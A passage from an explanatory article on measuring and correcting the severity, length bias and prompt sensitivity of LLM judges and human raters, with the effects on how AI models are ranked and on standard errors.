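Adding response features such as length to the correction can change the ranking. On both data sets, the judges preferred shorter responses than people did. For GPT-4.1 on BigGen Bench, the estimated effect was −0.39 for each standard deviation of length. If β is 1 and the judge gives equal scores to two responses that differ in length by one standard deviation, the correction puts the longer one 0.39 logits ahead. An AI model that writes long answers could therefore overtake one that writes short answers.

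Whether that improves the ranking depends on why people preferred longer responses. They may have valued the extra detail, or they may have been impressed by the length. Maia Polo and colleagues accept that human bias may cause a gap between people and judges. The correction makes the judge grade more like the people in the data, whether or not those people graded well.

Maia Polo and colleagues also treat all the human raters as one, with a single set of cut-points. If lenient raters happened to grade more of the long responses, Bridge's estimates would show their leniency as a preference for length. When human raters are assigned unevenly, an evaluator should estimate each rater's severity before using their grades to correct a judge.

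### When the judge's instructions change

An automated judge's grades also depend on how the evaluator words the instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave judges an original prompt and three variants with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They fitted a graded response model in which each output had the same latent quality under every prompt, but each prompt had its own discrimination and cut-points, as if it were a separate rater.

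They required a judge to pass two checks. For *prompt consistency*, they measured how much latent quality varied among outputs with the same grade under each of the four prompts. The standard deviation of these four figures had to be less than 10% of their average. For *reliability*, more than 70% of the variance in the quality estimates had to come from differences between outputs rather than uncertainty.

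On SummEval, a set of summaries graded for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, only nine of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed both the reliability check and the prompt consistency check. Twenty-four passed the reliability check, so most of the failures were on prompt consistency. GPT-4o passed on every criterion except coherence, where its reliability was 0.94 but its prompt variation was 29%.

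Neither check directly measures severity. If a synonym made a judge one grade harsher on everything, the cut-points would move, but the spread of quality within each grade might hardly change. High reliability is also weak evidence of good grading when all the grades come from one judge, because a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing will also be highly reliable.

Choi and colleagues also propose comparing the distribution of a judge's quality estimates with one from human grades. If the two distributions are equally wide but far apart, they interpret the distance as a sign that the judge is more lenient or more severe than the human graders. But their model assumes that latent quality averages zero. If they fit it separately to the judge and the human graders, a difference in leniency should mostly move the cut-points, with little effect on the distributions' positions. As in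 the news-summary analysis, the problem is that comparing levels requires a common zero point.

### Similar correlations, very different severities

The essay audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) avoided that problem by having every automated judge score the same texts. Because students wrote the texts, the audit is evidence about automated graders but not about how AI models should rank. Its main data were 977 Brazilian practice essays with scores from 0 to 1,000, and 12 judges scored each essay three times.

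The judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation could pick a lenient or very severe one without noticing. On a second set of essays, in English, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

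The audit also tested whether adjusting for severity changed how the judges ranked by weighted kappa with the human scores. It estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays and used those estimates to correct the scores on the other half. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could only detect large reversals, so smaller ones could still be real.

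Severity matters more when the judge changes between comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. If judges behaved similarly on AI outputs, a developer who graded an old model with one version of a judge and a new model with the next could mistake a harsher judge for a worse model. The audit recommends having both versions score a fixed set of texts to catch such changes. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift, took about 100.

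A correction estimated on one kind of text may not work on another. Some judges' severity relative to the others changed considerably between the Portuguese and English essays. It also changed when a judge gave one overall score instead of five separate ones. Rewording the instructions changed the judges' order of severity only a little in Portuguese but much more in English. Developers should therefore estimate a judge's severity on their own outputs, with the rubric and prompt they intend to use.

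### Retraining, adjusting and widening

Estimates of rater severity can help an evaluator decide which raters to retrain, how to adjust scores and how much to trust a ranking. These uses need different evidence, and an estimate that is good enough for one may be too rough for another.

Retraining requires the least precision because it starts with a conversation. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on each measure. With 15 raters, this rule will usually flag the most extreme person at each end even if everyone rates well. It would be better to flag raters whose difference from the others is large enough to matter and clearly larger than its standard error.

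The flagged rater may also be right. R04, R10 and R12 were the severe raters in the news-summary data, but they were also the ones whose grades did not cluster near 7, so they may have noticed faults that the others missed. Before retraining R10 to match the group, a developer should have everyone grade a few summaries with known errors. If retraining changes how a rater grades, the analyst should treat the later grades as a new rater's, because the old severity estimate no longer applies.

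Adjusting scores is worthwhile when raters graded different mixtures of AI models and shared enough outputs for the correction to be larger than its standard error. Otherwise, collecting more shared outputs will help more than choosing a more elaborate statistical model. Reporting the raw ranking next to the adjusted one lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the adjustment.

Even a good adjustment leaves some errors. In the essay audit, 100 human-scored essays were enough to estimate each judge's average offset. For one severe judge, subtracting that offset cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a 600-point pass mark from 56% to 10%. But the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Subtracting the offset corrected the judge's average score, but its scores for particular essays still differed from the human scores.

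Widening the uncertainty is useful even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.3 points, and each model has 400 outputs, each graded once. Grades from the same rater have a standard deviation of 1 point, and raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The table gives the standard error of A's lead under three assumptions.

| Treatment of raters | Standard error | A's lead in standard errors |
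|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.07 | 4.2 |
| The same five raters grade both models equally often, but their preference for A varies by 0.2 points | 0.11 | 2.6 |
| Five raters grade A and another five grade B | 0.32 | 0.9 |

A leads by 0.3 points in every row. With separate panels, an evaluator who ignored the raters would report a clear win for A, even though its lead is smaller than the error we would expect from the choice of raters alone.

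Adjusted scores also need wider intervals. If an analyst subtracts estimated severities and treats the corrected grades as exact, the intervals leave out the error in those estimates. Estimating raters and AI models together avoids this if the analyst calculates the uncertainty of the difference between two models. Severity errors that affect both models equally then cancel, while those that affect only one stay in the interval.
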